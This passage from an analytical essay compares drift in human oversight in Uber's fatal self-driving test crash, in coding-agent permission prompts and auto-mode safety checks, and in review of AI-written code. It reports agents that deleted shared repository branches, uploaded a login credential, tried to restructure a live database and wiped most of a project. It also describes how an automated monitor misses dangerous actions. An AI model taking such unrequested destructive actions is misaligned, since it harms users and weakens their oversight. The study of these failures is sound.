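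| Was the departure ordinary in the group? | Probably not | One operator became the official practice | Rare checks were ordinary |
| Did it happen without a decision? | Yes | No | Partly |

Phone use looks more like a concealed individual habit than practical drift by the group. Uber displayed posters against it, fired people for it and urged operators to report one another. Flavio Beltran, who had designed the "It Can Wait" poster, lost his job after he took a photo as a colleague passed in another car. However, although the written penalty was dismissal, Uber fired only nine of the 18 operators it caught and gave the other nine more training. The cases that led to training may have been milder, or managers may have come to see phone use as less serious than the written penalty implied. The second possibility would be a form of drift in how managers enforced the rules, rather than in how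 operators drove.

Uber's management openly decided to change to one operator, so everyone who drove alone after October 2017 was following the current procedure. A check for broken rules would have missed the problem, because finding it required asking whether the new procedure was safe. Uber had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also covered that role, but had no background in safety management.

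Supervision is harder to classify as drift from written procedures. A supervisor told Wired that managers had chosen not to watch operators live because they did not want operators to feel spied on, which was a deliberate decision rather than drift. But Barentine said that regular checks, rides with operators and improvement plans for weak performers also seemed to lapse in Tempe. If he is right, managers drifted from their earlier custom, but it is unclear whether any written rule specified how often to make those checks.

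Uber's drug-testing policy is a better example of a written rule that managers neglected. It required tests before employment, at random, on reasonable suspicion and after accidents. Vasquez never took one, even after the crash, although her supervisor came to the scene. The NTSB found that Uber applied the policy sporadically. Even this may not be drift, since Uber may never have applied the policy consistently. The missed tests also did not contribute to the crash, because the NTSB ruled out impairment as a factor.

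Snook's theory fits this case best in the relationship between the engineers and the operators. The engineers built a car that was acceptably safe only if the operator watched the road, and they had no regular evidence about whether operators did. Better supervision could have supplied that evidence before the fatal crash.

### Who took the blame

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The agency does not assign legal fault.

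Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they asked another county to decide whether to bring charges. That county's attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), found no basis for holding the company criminally liable and returned the case. She also recommended an expert analysis of what the operator could have seen, because the video probably did not depict the events accurately. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

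Elish (2019) offers an explanation for outcomes like this in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a "moral crumple zone", the human operator nearest to an accident absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it. Elish developed the idea from the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. She argues that news coverage of both focused on operators who had only limited control over the automation. She observes that coverage of the Tempe crash also turned quickly to the person behind the wheel.

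Elish does not think this always happens. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not tell from the machine that it had malfunctioned, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became widely known.

The opposing argument is that Vasquez had a clear duty and knew it. According to WSIU, the prosecutor told the judge that "the defendant had one job and one job only," which was to watch the road. The article in the Arizona State Law Journal questions whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but the NTSB's estimate of two to four seconds weakens that defence. Vasquez also had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, whose instruments did not directly show the level of cooling water. She had a clear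 view of Herzberg and could have taken over at any moment by braking or steering.

Her duty is a good reason to hold her responsible, but it does not excuse Uber. The company employed 254 operators in Tempe and had already caught 18 people across its program breaking the same rule. It could expect that an operator would eventually be looking at a phone when the software failed. On the Visual Expert website, Green criticizes the NTSB for accepting that people are poor monitors and then naming the monitor as the probable cause. His criticism is persuasive, although the agency also described Uber's failings at length. Elish's idea fits the criminal case better than the NTSB's investigation, since only Vasquez faced punishment in court.

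### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put a second operator back in each car and kept the Volvo's emergency braking on. It also removed the one-second delay before braking and changed the software to allow for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. Operators now signed the phone policy separately, and a new safety department, independent of the development teams, took over operator training.

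The most direct remedy for the missing supervision was a new camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away from the road for several seconds. The supervisor then reviewed the video, so managers no longer had to wait for a colleague to report an inattentive driver. In 2019 the NTSB judged that the camera and the second operator had begun to address the problem, and it recommended that federal regulators check whether other developers had adequate plans for monitoring their operators.

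This kind of camera measures where a driver is looking, but a driver can look at the road without taking in what is on it. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a mandatory break after two.

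## Permission prompts in coding agents

Uber's operators had to notice for themselves when the car needed them. Most companies that make coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's behalf, instead have the agent show a permission prompt before it runs a command or changes a file. The prompt asks the developer to allow or refuse that one action. The developer should read it and judge whether the action is safe and fits the task. In theory, this is a stronger check than Uber's, because the agent waits for an answer and a developer who looks away only delays the work.

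In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent was working. The prompts exist because agents sometimes attempt harmful actions. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, lists examples from its internal log in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository, another uploaded an engineer's login credential to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to agents taking more initiative than the user intended. Most of the data on how people answer permission prompts come from Claude Code.

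### From reading to switching off

A developer might install a coding agent and ask it to repair a failing test. For the first week she reads every request to run the test or edit a line, though nearly identical requests appear dozens of times a day. By the second week she only glances at the name of the command before approving it. Then she chooses "don't ask again" for the test command. Later she gives the agent standing permission to run any Python code, because it writes a slightly different script each time. One evening, with a deadline the next morning, she starts the agent in a mode that skips all the prompts. The work goes well, and she uses the same mode the next day.

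This developer is invented, but Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) heard similar accounts when they interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. One had worried about permissions at first, but noticed that the requests were all alike and "stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool, and sometimes bypassed the prompts from the start. A third described having three hours to deliver a piece of work and reading nothing the agent produced.

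Salerno and colleagues then surveyed 115 practitioners and asked 107 of them about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful about requests over time. On a separate question about attention, 70.1 percent said they paid close attention, and 25.2 percent said their attention was limited or had declined. Nobody observed the respondents at work, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share who had become less careful is probably higher.

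Many respondents had become selective rather than careless. About three-quarters looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 61.7 percent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Reading the dangerous requests and approving the rest unread could be a sensible use of attention, but it works only if people can recognize a dangerous request, which a survey cannot establish.

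*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that 49.5 percent of people actively using Claude Code from the command line in June had written at least one rule that let it run certain commands without asking. Anthropic says that 5 percent allowed every command, and that another 43 percent allowed programs such as Python that can run almost any script, which in practice is nearly the same. These appear to be shares of all active users, since together they come close to 49.5 percent. If so, almost everyone who had written a rule had written a very broad one. The share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62 percent of users had either bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25 percent of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed.

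These figures do not measure how much risk people were taking. Some developers run their agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where a bad command can do little damage, and several of Salerno's interviewees said this was why they relaxed. A developer who bypasses the prompts inside a sandbox may be safer than one who clicks through them on a machine that holds the company's passwords.

An earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, suggests that people grant agents more freedom as they gain experience. According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve everything automatically about 20 percent of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40 percent. Anthropic called it a "steady accumulation of trust". The Decoder mentions other likely influences, including more ambitious tasks and a better product.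 The people who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. Experienced users also interrupted the agent somewhat more often, so some may have switched from judging each step in advance to watching the agent as it worked.

### Do people still read the requests?

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93 percent of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97 percent. It attributed this to approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many similar requests. A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, since careful readers would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless. The rise from 93 to 97 percent is also weak evidence, because the AI models behind the agent changed in those months and its users may have changed too.

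Anthropic's comparison with plans is more useful. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, but only 3 percent of its permission requests, so they are clearly willing to refuse the agent. But a developer can reject a safe plan because she wants a different design, and developers seem to watch most for problems of this kind. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers in August and September 2026. It found that 65 percent had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, while only 34 percent had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Part of the gap between the two rejection rates therefore exists because plans give developers more to object to.

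Wu and colleagues also asked the developers about approving seven kinds of action, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was nearly as high, at 61 percent, among those who carefully reviewed the finished code. For individual kinds of action, it ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or outside services. Approving without close review can be reasonable for a familiar, low-risk action, and Wu and colleagues do not count it as a mistake.

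Among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more without close review. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven kinds of action. The survey collected self-reports at one point in time, so it cannot explain either pattern, but it gives employers reason to doubt that warning people about incidents will make them read more closely.

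### The planted-command experiment

In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment that tested whether people notice a dangerous permission request. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in an environment set up for the purpose. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so an approval did no damage.

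Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. Testers refused it about 17 percent of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of the time after 50 or more other prompts.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, because the article that reported it also announced that an automated check would replace the prompts by default. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it, so they were probably less careful than a developer at work. However, they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The 13.6 percent figure is good evidence that people can miss an obvious danger in a prompt, but it is a poor estimate of how often professionals miss one in their own projects.

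The decline over the session is even weaker evidence. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 17 percent and the 5 percent come from different groups of testers. These groups would be broadly comparable if Anthropic had randomized the command's position for each tester, but it reports only that the command came "partway through each session". Testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, and they might have missed the command wherever it appeared. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but it could have other causes.

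Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it would account for only a small part of the failure. About 83 percent of testers approved the dangerous command when they had seen few prompts before it. They may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from other software or not understood what they were reading, and shorter sessions would fix neither problem.

### What a prompt shows

A permission request can be hard to understand even for a user who reads it. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that damaged or leaked files or had a flaw that could let them do so. Problems with human review contributed to 105 of these cases. In 80 of the 105, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision (some reports fell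 into both groups). A prompt typically shows the command, but the user needs to know which files it will read, change or delete. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it approves everything in the script.

One user of Cursor, another coding agent, turned off its deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and it later deleted 90 percent of the project. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40 percent described harm that was at least partly permanent.

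Dekker's point about missing comparisons applies to this collection. People post about disasters but rarely about uneventful sessions with the prompts switched off, so the reports cannot show how often bypassing the prompts ends badly. Human review was also not the most common weakness. Zhong and colleagues found that failures in the software that runs the model and enforces its limits contributed to 218 of the reports, and the model's own mistakes contributed to 168.

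Clearer information might improve people's decisions. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, less often approved four sensitive kinds of action, including destructive commands, without careful review. They suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Another possible explanation is that careful people read both diffs and prompts.

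### Rules written in advance

If people judge requests badly in the middle of other work, asking them beforehand may help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions involving email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks. The other seven went beyond what the person had requested, such as reading their bank transactions or publicly announcing that the person was travelling.

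One group approved or refused every action. Another decided on only ten actions that an AI model had picked, including all seven unrequested ones. The remaining participants first wrote four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The people who answered every prompt blocked 59.6 percent of the unrequested actions. Those who had written rules in advance blocked about 40 percent, and the gap was 20.1 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The rules had little effect because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They then approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40 percent for the people who decided on every action and 46 percent for those who decided only on the model's ten. People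 had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in the rule-writing group.

Some participants approved actions they had rejected in the abstract. Yan had asked everyone beforehand how the assistant should handle a set of examples. In 56 cases, a rule-writer had answered "never" for an unrequested action and later received a permission prompt for it. They approved the action in 24 of those cases. The rule-writers still felt about as much in control as the other participants.

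Yan's experiment does not show why the rule-writers approved more, and nothing real was at stake in it. Yan added some of the rule-writers later without random assignment, although the result was similar without them. The finding is stronger evidence against broad rules with an easy middle option than against advance rules in general. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked every unrequested look at private data without interfering with the tasks, but only 10 of the 35 rule-writers chose it.

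Even the weakest group of Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers. The studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but some of the differences may help explain the gap. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of everyday actions and had no other work to do, while Anthropic's testers had to interpret a technical command in the middle of a coding task.

### Handing approval to an automated check

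Anthropic responded in March 2026 with auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with an automated check. On August 14 it began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. A separate AI model compares potentially harmful actions with what the user asked for, and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond the request. The agent then tries a safer approach or asks the user. After repeated blocks, the manual prompts return.

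Anthropic ran the check on the same commands that its 1,053 testers had seen. The check blocked 937 of the commands, or 89 percent, and did equally well early and late in a session. It stopped 800 commands that testers had approved. Testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through, and the other 110 got past both.

In March, the check did somewhat worse on a harder set of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions at Anthropic, missing about nine (17 percent). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic acknowledged that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes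 changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to real work than the experiment, but the comparison is weaker because people chose which mode to use, and those who kept the manual prompts may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they are not overall rates of harm for either mode.

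Willison (2026), an independent software developer who writes about AI tools, agreed that automatic checking was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He pointed out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. When auto mode first appeared, he had said he would rather run agents in a sandbox, whose fixed limits do not depend on an AI model's judgment.

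People may also come to trust the automated check too much, as Uber's operators could with a car that nearly always drove well. Wu and colleagues raise a similar concern about agents that become more reliable, citing the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Developers therefore have far fewer occasions to look at what the agent is doing, and when a request appears, they may assume the check has already dealt with anything dangerous.

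In Yan's study, participants who saw only ten requests blocked 53.9 percent of the unrequested actions, no more than those who saw all eighteen. This is a little evidence against the idea, which supporters of auto mode might hold, that people read more carefully when they see fewer requests. But a difference of eight prompts on one short day is a weak test, and none of these studies measured how closely people read the remaining requests after months of using auto mode.

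Wang and colleagues argue that people must stay involved because only the user knows what the user wants. As support, they noted that none of the 21 products they examined relied on an AI model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Anthropic's new default weakens that evidence, since a model now decides most cases without asking anyone. But the March misses still support the argument itself, because in most of them the check was wrong about what the user had agreed to.

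Whether auto mode improves safety depends on what it replaces. A check that stops most dangerous actions is a clear gain for the quarter of sessions that used to begin with no prompts, and probably also for people who approve requests without reading them. The minority who read every request closely may lose some protection if they accept the new default.

Zhong and colleagues propose a different remedy, which makes a missed warning less harmful. Their experimental system holds an agent's file changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them, and interrupts the work only for sensitive access, such as reading a password file. At the end, the user sees a list of what actually changed. In 11 test tasks with hidden damaging side effects, agents using the system noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the user could still reject it. This gives people better information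 and a chance to undo mistakes, though they could also start accepting a long list of changes at the end of every session without reading it.

### Settings, habits and drift

Practical drift can occur only where there is a written rule, and many developers have none. Claude Code used to ask for permission by default, but that default did not require anyone to read the requests, and a developer working alone may have no procedure to follow. An employer can create a rule by requiring a person to review each risky command. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63 percent of developers said they required approval or warnings before risky actions, and 64 percent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, so at least a quarter must have done both.

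Where a rule does exist, clicking through prompts without reading them is the behavior that most resembles drift, because people do it repeatedly without anyone deciding that they should. The prompt still appears and the person still answers it, so the check can become a ritual. It is less clear that skimming also becomes normal within a team, because developers mostly do it alone. Wu and colleagues found that the freedom people gave their agents varied much more between developers than between types of work, which suggests personal habit. But the respondents came from many workplaces, so some of that variation may be between teams. Anthropic reports that fatigue was pushing engineers at the software company Gusto toward bypassing the checks entirely, which sounds more like a shared practice.

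Standing permissions and bypass modes are harder to classify because vendors offer them as settings, so someone who clicks "don't ask again" is using the product as intended. If that person has the authority to decide how the agent works, the click openly changes the procedure, though hastily. An engineer whose employer requires human approval usually lacks that authority, even though the software presents it as an ordinary option.

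Such choices also accumulate. Wang and colleagues observe that "always allow" clicks only widen what an agent may do, and that the products have no good way of narrowing it again. A team could therefore move far from its written policy through hundreds of small decisions, without anyone thinking they had decided to abandon it. An employer can at least inspect the saved settings, but skimming leaves no such record. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20 percent of developers logged or audited what their agents did.

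Auto mode was introduced openly, like Uber's decision to put one operator in each car. Employers can set the mode centrally, as Garner Health did when it made auto mode the default for its 550 employees. When Anthropic changed the default in August, it left enterprise customers on the old default for the time being and promised to notify their administrators before switching them. An employer whose written procedure still says that a person approves every command will then have to change either the setting or the procedure.

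## Human review of code written by AI

Permission prompts cover what an agent does while it works. Many software teams also safeguard the finished result by requiring a second person to read and approve a change before anyone merges it into the team's shared code. The developer submits the change as a pull request, which shows the lines it would add or remove. A colleague then comments on it, asks for corrections or approves it.

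The best-known purpose of human review is to catch faults. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller et al., 2026) lists several others, including spreading knowledge of the code, training newcomers and controlling what goes into the product. Approval also makes a second person responsible for the change. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which most changes resulting from review improved the code's structure or documentation rather than fixing faults. A team that judges review only by the faults it catches will therefore undervalue it.

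The rule works if colleagues can read code about as fast as others write it, but agents write it faster than that. One engineer told Anthropic that he had started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests waiting in the morning. Agarwal and colleagues analyzed thousands of blog posts and Reddit threads, in which developers described two further problems: AI-written code looks polished, which makes reviewers less careful, and there is often no human author who can explain why it was written that way. These are opinions, some of them from companies with products to sell, so they are more useful as hypotheses than as evidence.

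### Do people review AI-written changes less?

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests that people submitted with and without an AI agent's help, in the same open-source projects over the same period. Among merged changes, 79 percent of those made with AI had no comment or review from anyone except the submitter and automated tools, compared with 19.8 percent of those made without it. Among contributors who owned none of the project's existing code, the average change took about four hours to merge with AI and 3.7 days without it.

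By contrast, when the agent submitted changes from its own account, people commented on them about as often as on human-written ones, and only 1.3 percent closed without any human comment or review. Part of this difference may come from how Gao and colleagues counted, because they ignored submitters' comments on their own changes. If a developer carefully reads an agent's work and then submits it under her own name, her review isn't recorded in the data, but if the agent submits the same work and she replies to it, she counts as a reviewer.

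The developer may therefore have done some of the missing review before submitting the code. This could catch many faults, especially since she didn't write the code and can read it more objectively. But she wrote the request, so she may overlook whatever she forgot to ask for. Her review also doesn't teach anyone else on the team how the code works.

Easier work is another possible explanation. Gao and colleagues suspect that people mostly used AI for simple tasks, though they did not test this. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that reviewers finished faster when a pull request had a well-structured description, but such a description may also be a sign of simpler or better code. Smaller changes are a less convincing explanation, because studies disagree about whether agents' changes are smaller or larger than people's.

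Some studies find more discussion of AI-written code than of human-written code. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), changes from four of the five agents drew more comments on average than human-written changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code.

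The measured rate of review depends heavily on which projects are counted. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61 percent of 33,596 agent-written pull requests received no review at all, and that most of the rest were reviewed only by AI systems. But in the projects for which the study also had human-written pull requests, 29 percent of the agents' pull requests went unreviewed, compared with 35 percent of the human ones. The study's counts imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30 percent of each group. About a quarter of people's comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with under 2 percent of their comments on human-written ones.

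The trend is also more encouraging than the 79 percent figure alone. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent by early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written changes. They warn that such results depend on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer or the author. For 40.1 percent of agent-written changes, that developer was the only person who examined the code. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5 percent.

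### What reviewers do with the code in front of them

Comments are a poor measure of attention because a reviewer can read closely and write nothing. Khojah and colleagues measured reading more directly by tracking the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw the same passage without one.

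Participants spent longer looking at the labelled passages, up to 60 percent longer for the more complex code. Judging by how far their eyes jumped between points, they did not read these passages more thoroughly. Twenty of the 32 said they had applied the same criteria to both kinds of code. The researchers had planted faults in the files but did not measure how many the participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time improved the review. Participants may have spent some of that time reading the prompt printed in each label, which 14 of them used in their review.

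The experiment is good evidence that an AI label doesn't by itself make people careless. It cannot show what happens after months of reviewing, because each session lasted an hour and the participants knew someone was recording their eyes.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes on GitHub between January and July 2025. From the earlier half of each person's reviews to the later half, the share that ended in approval rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, people's comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. The agent-written changes had not become smaller. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything.

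Yu and colleagues think habit explains the increase in approvals better than justified trust does, because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers would find less to comment on. The agents' makers updated them during those months, and the study did not measure whether the code improved. Reviewers may also have learned to give the agents clearer tasks. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), found that the comments people still wrote had not become vaguer or more repetitive. This is weak evidence against general carelessness, because reviewers could comment carefully on some changes and approve others unread.

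Agarwal and colleagues present Yu's result as the opposite of their own, but both could be correct, because more changes may get a human reviewer while each review becomes less thorough.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from inside a company. It analyzes 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company roughly reached the goal after ten months, by which time it labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-authored.

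The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Reviews in which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent of changes, while approvals without a comment stayed at about 50 percent. Nearly all of the decline in human review was therefore in reviews with comments, which give some evidence that the reviewer thought about the change.

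When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, AI-authored changes were as likely to get a human review as the others and received about 9 percent more human comments. This suggests that reviews became less thorough more because of workload than because of misplaced trust in AI. Smaller changes cannot explain the decline, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

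It is unclear whether the code got worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly. They also caution that these measures miss many defects, service failures and problems that make code hard to maintain. Maintenance problems could take years to appear.

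The company's experience is only partly drift. Late in the period, it openly began approving some code changes automatically after an AI review. The decline in reviews with comments looks more like drift because it could happen through thousands of hurried approvals without anyone deciding on it. But reviewers who approve without comment may be complying fully with a rule that requires only approval. Even before the boom, people did not review 11 percent of changes, so the company may never have required human review of everything. Open-source projects may also lack such a requirement. Gao and colleagues checked 145 projects whose documents mentioned AI agents, and only 19 gave any guidance on using them.

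### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, news outlets reported that Amazon had tightened its review of AI-assisted code after a series of outages. Four serious incidents had hit its shopping site in one week, including one that blocked purchases for six hours. According to The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted changes. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, writes that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents. Someone reportedly deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss the document.

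Amazon denies much of this. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. Amazon also says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools are false, and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need the senior sign-off. The two accounts conflict, so that rule is best treated as unconfirmed.

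Two other changes are better supported. One is a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes it based on reports of internal documents. According to NDTV, engineers had to document each change to these systems and get two reviews before releasing it. Such a temporary rule is compatible with Amazon's denial if it covered everyone who worked on those systems, whether or not they used AI.

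Amazon itself confirmed the other change. GeekWire reports that the company made peer review mandatory for access to live systems after a December 2025 interruption, in one region in mainland China, to a tool its cloud customers use to track their spending. The Stack quotes a senior employee who told the Financial Times that engineers let an AI agent resolve a problem "without intervention". The employee said AI errors had caused two outages, but Amazon says the second never happened.

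Neither change is evidence of earlier drift. If peer review for live systems only became mandatory after the interruption, engineers who let an agent work alone may not have broken any rule. Amazon's response does fit what Snook expects after an accident. His theory also predicts that engineers will start to treat the second review as a formality if it slows ordinary work and seldom finds anything. A 90-day limit may help prevent this if Amazon has built better safeguards by the time it expires.

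### When one person starts the author, the tester and the reviewer

Approval can become a formality through steps that each seem reasonable. A reviewer with twice as many changes to read first stops commenting on style. Then she notices that an AI reviewer has already commented and that the automated tests pass, so she reads only the description. The record shows an approval whether or not she read the code. The author knows that a colleague and an AI system will both look at the change, so he submits work he has only skimmed. Each person relies on the other checks, which is the weakness Rasmussen saw in overlapping defences.

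A team can also keep every step of its review procedure but stop having a second person check the code. Suppose a developer asks one agent to write a feature for refunding customers, another to test it and a third to review it. She forgets to say that a refund must not exceed the original payment. The first agent leaves out the limit, the second tests only what she described, and the third finds that the code matches her request. The tests and review pass, so she merges the change. A colleague who had not written the request might have asked about the limit. A different AI model could catch some mistakes that the first model tends to make, but it might still miss a requirement that nobody wrote down.

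Responsibility then falls on the developer, although she may not have read the code. An engineer quoted by Anthropic accepts this: "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." Holding her responsible is fair if she had the time and skill to check the change. It is less fair if her employer set a target she could meet only by not reading the code, which puts her in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. It also doesn't replace the second reader, because the team still has nobody else who understands the code.

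Employers can remove some of the ambiguity by defining who counts as a reviewer, including whether an AI review can replace a human one and whether the person who started the agent may approve its work. The Stack noted that Amazon had not said who a "peer" was, or whether the new requirement covered access by agents. Teams can also have a person check the AI's reviews before they take effect. The engineer with the overnight agent has Claude review his colleagues' pull requests, but checks each review himself before it goes out.

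### The case for review by risk

Some developers argue that teams should require human review only for risky changes, not for every change. A person would still have to read changes to passwords, payments or core data, but a spelling correction could go through automated checks alone. Agarwal and colleagues found wide disagreement about such policies, but their sources suggest that delays are shorter when teams review only important changes than when they must review everything.

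The best argument for letting some code changes skip human review is that reviewers may already not be reading every change properly, even where policy requires it. When they have too much to read, they give some changes less attention, and which ones may depend on fatigue or the time of day. A written policy at least makes the choice deliberate and lets others criticize it. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and monitoring which code people no longer read.

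One objection is that a change's risk is hard to judge from the outside. Size is a poor guide, because a one-line change to a setting can stop a whole service. If the author or the agent assigns the risk level, either has a reason to choose a level that avoids delay. It is safer to base the level on which parts of the system the change touches, and to have someone else maintain the list of parts and their levels. Another objection is that even dull changes teach people how the code works, so a team that reads only the difficult ones may become worse at reading them.

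A stable number of reversed changes, as at He's company, is not enough to justify dropping human review. A team would first need to know what its reviewers catch now. It could plant harmless faults in a sample of changes and compare how many its human reviewers and its AI reviewer find. One of the sources that Agarwal and colleagues collected reports that an AI reviewer called CodeRabbit caught about 82 percent of planted bugs, but a team's own code and typical mistakes may be very different from those in that test.

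The team could then take a random sample of the changes it plans to exempt and have people review them thoroughly. If they found no serious faults in 300 changes, the true rate of serious faults could still plausibly be as high as 1 percent. At that rate, a company that exempts 5,000 changes a month would have up to 50 serious faults a month, which might be acceptable in an internal reporting tool but not in a payment system. The team should also check that people use the time they save to read the risky changes more closely, and that someone can still explain and repair the exempted code. It would need to repeat the sampling as agents improve and the list of exemptions grows.

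## Citation checks at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell

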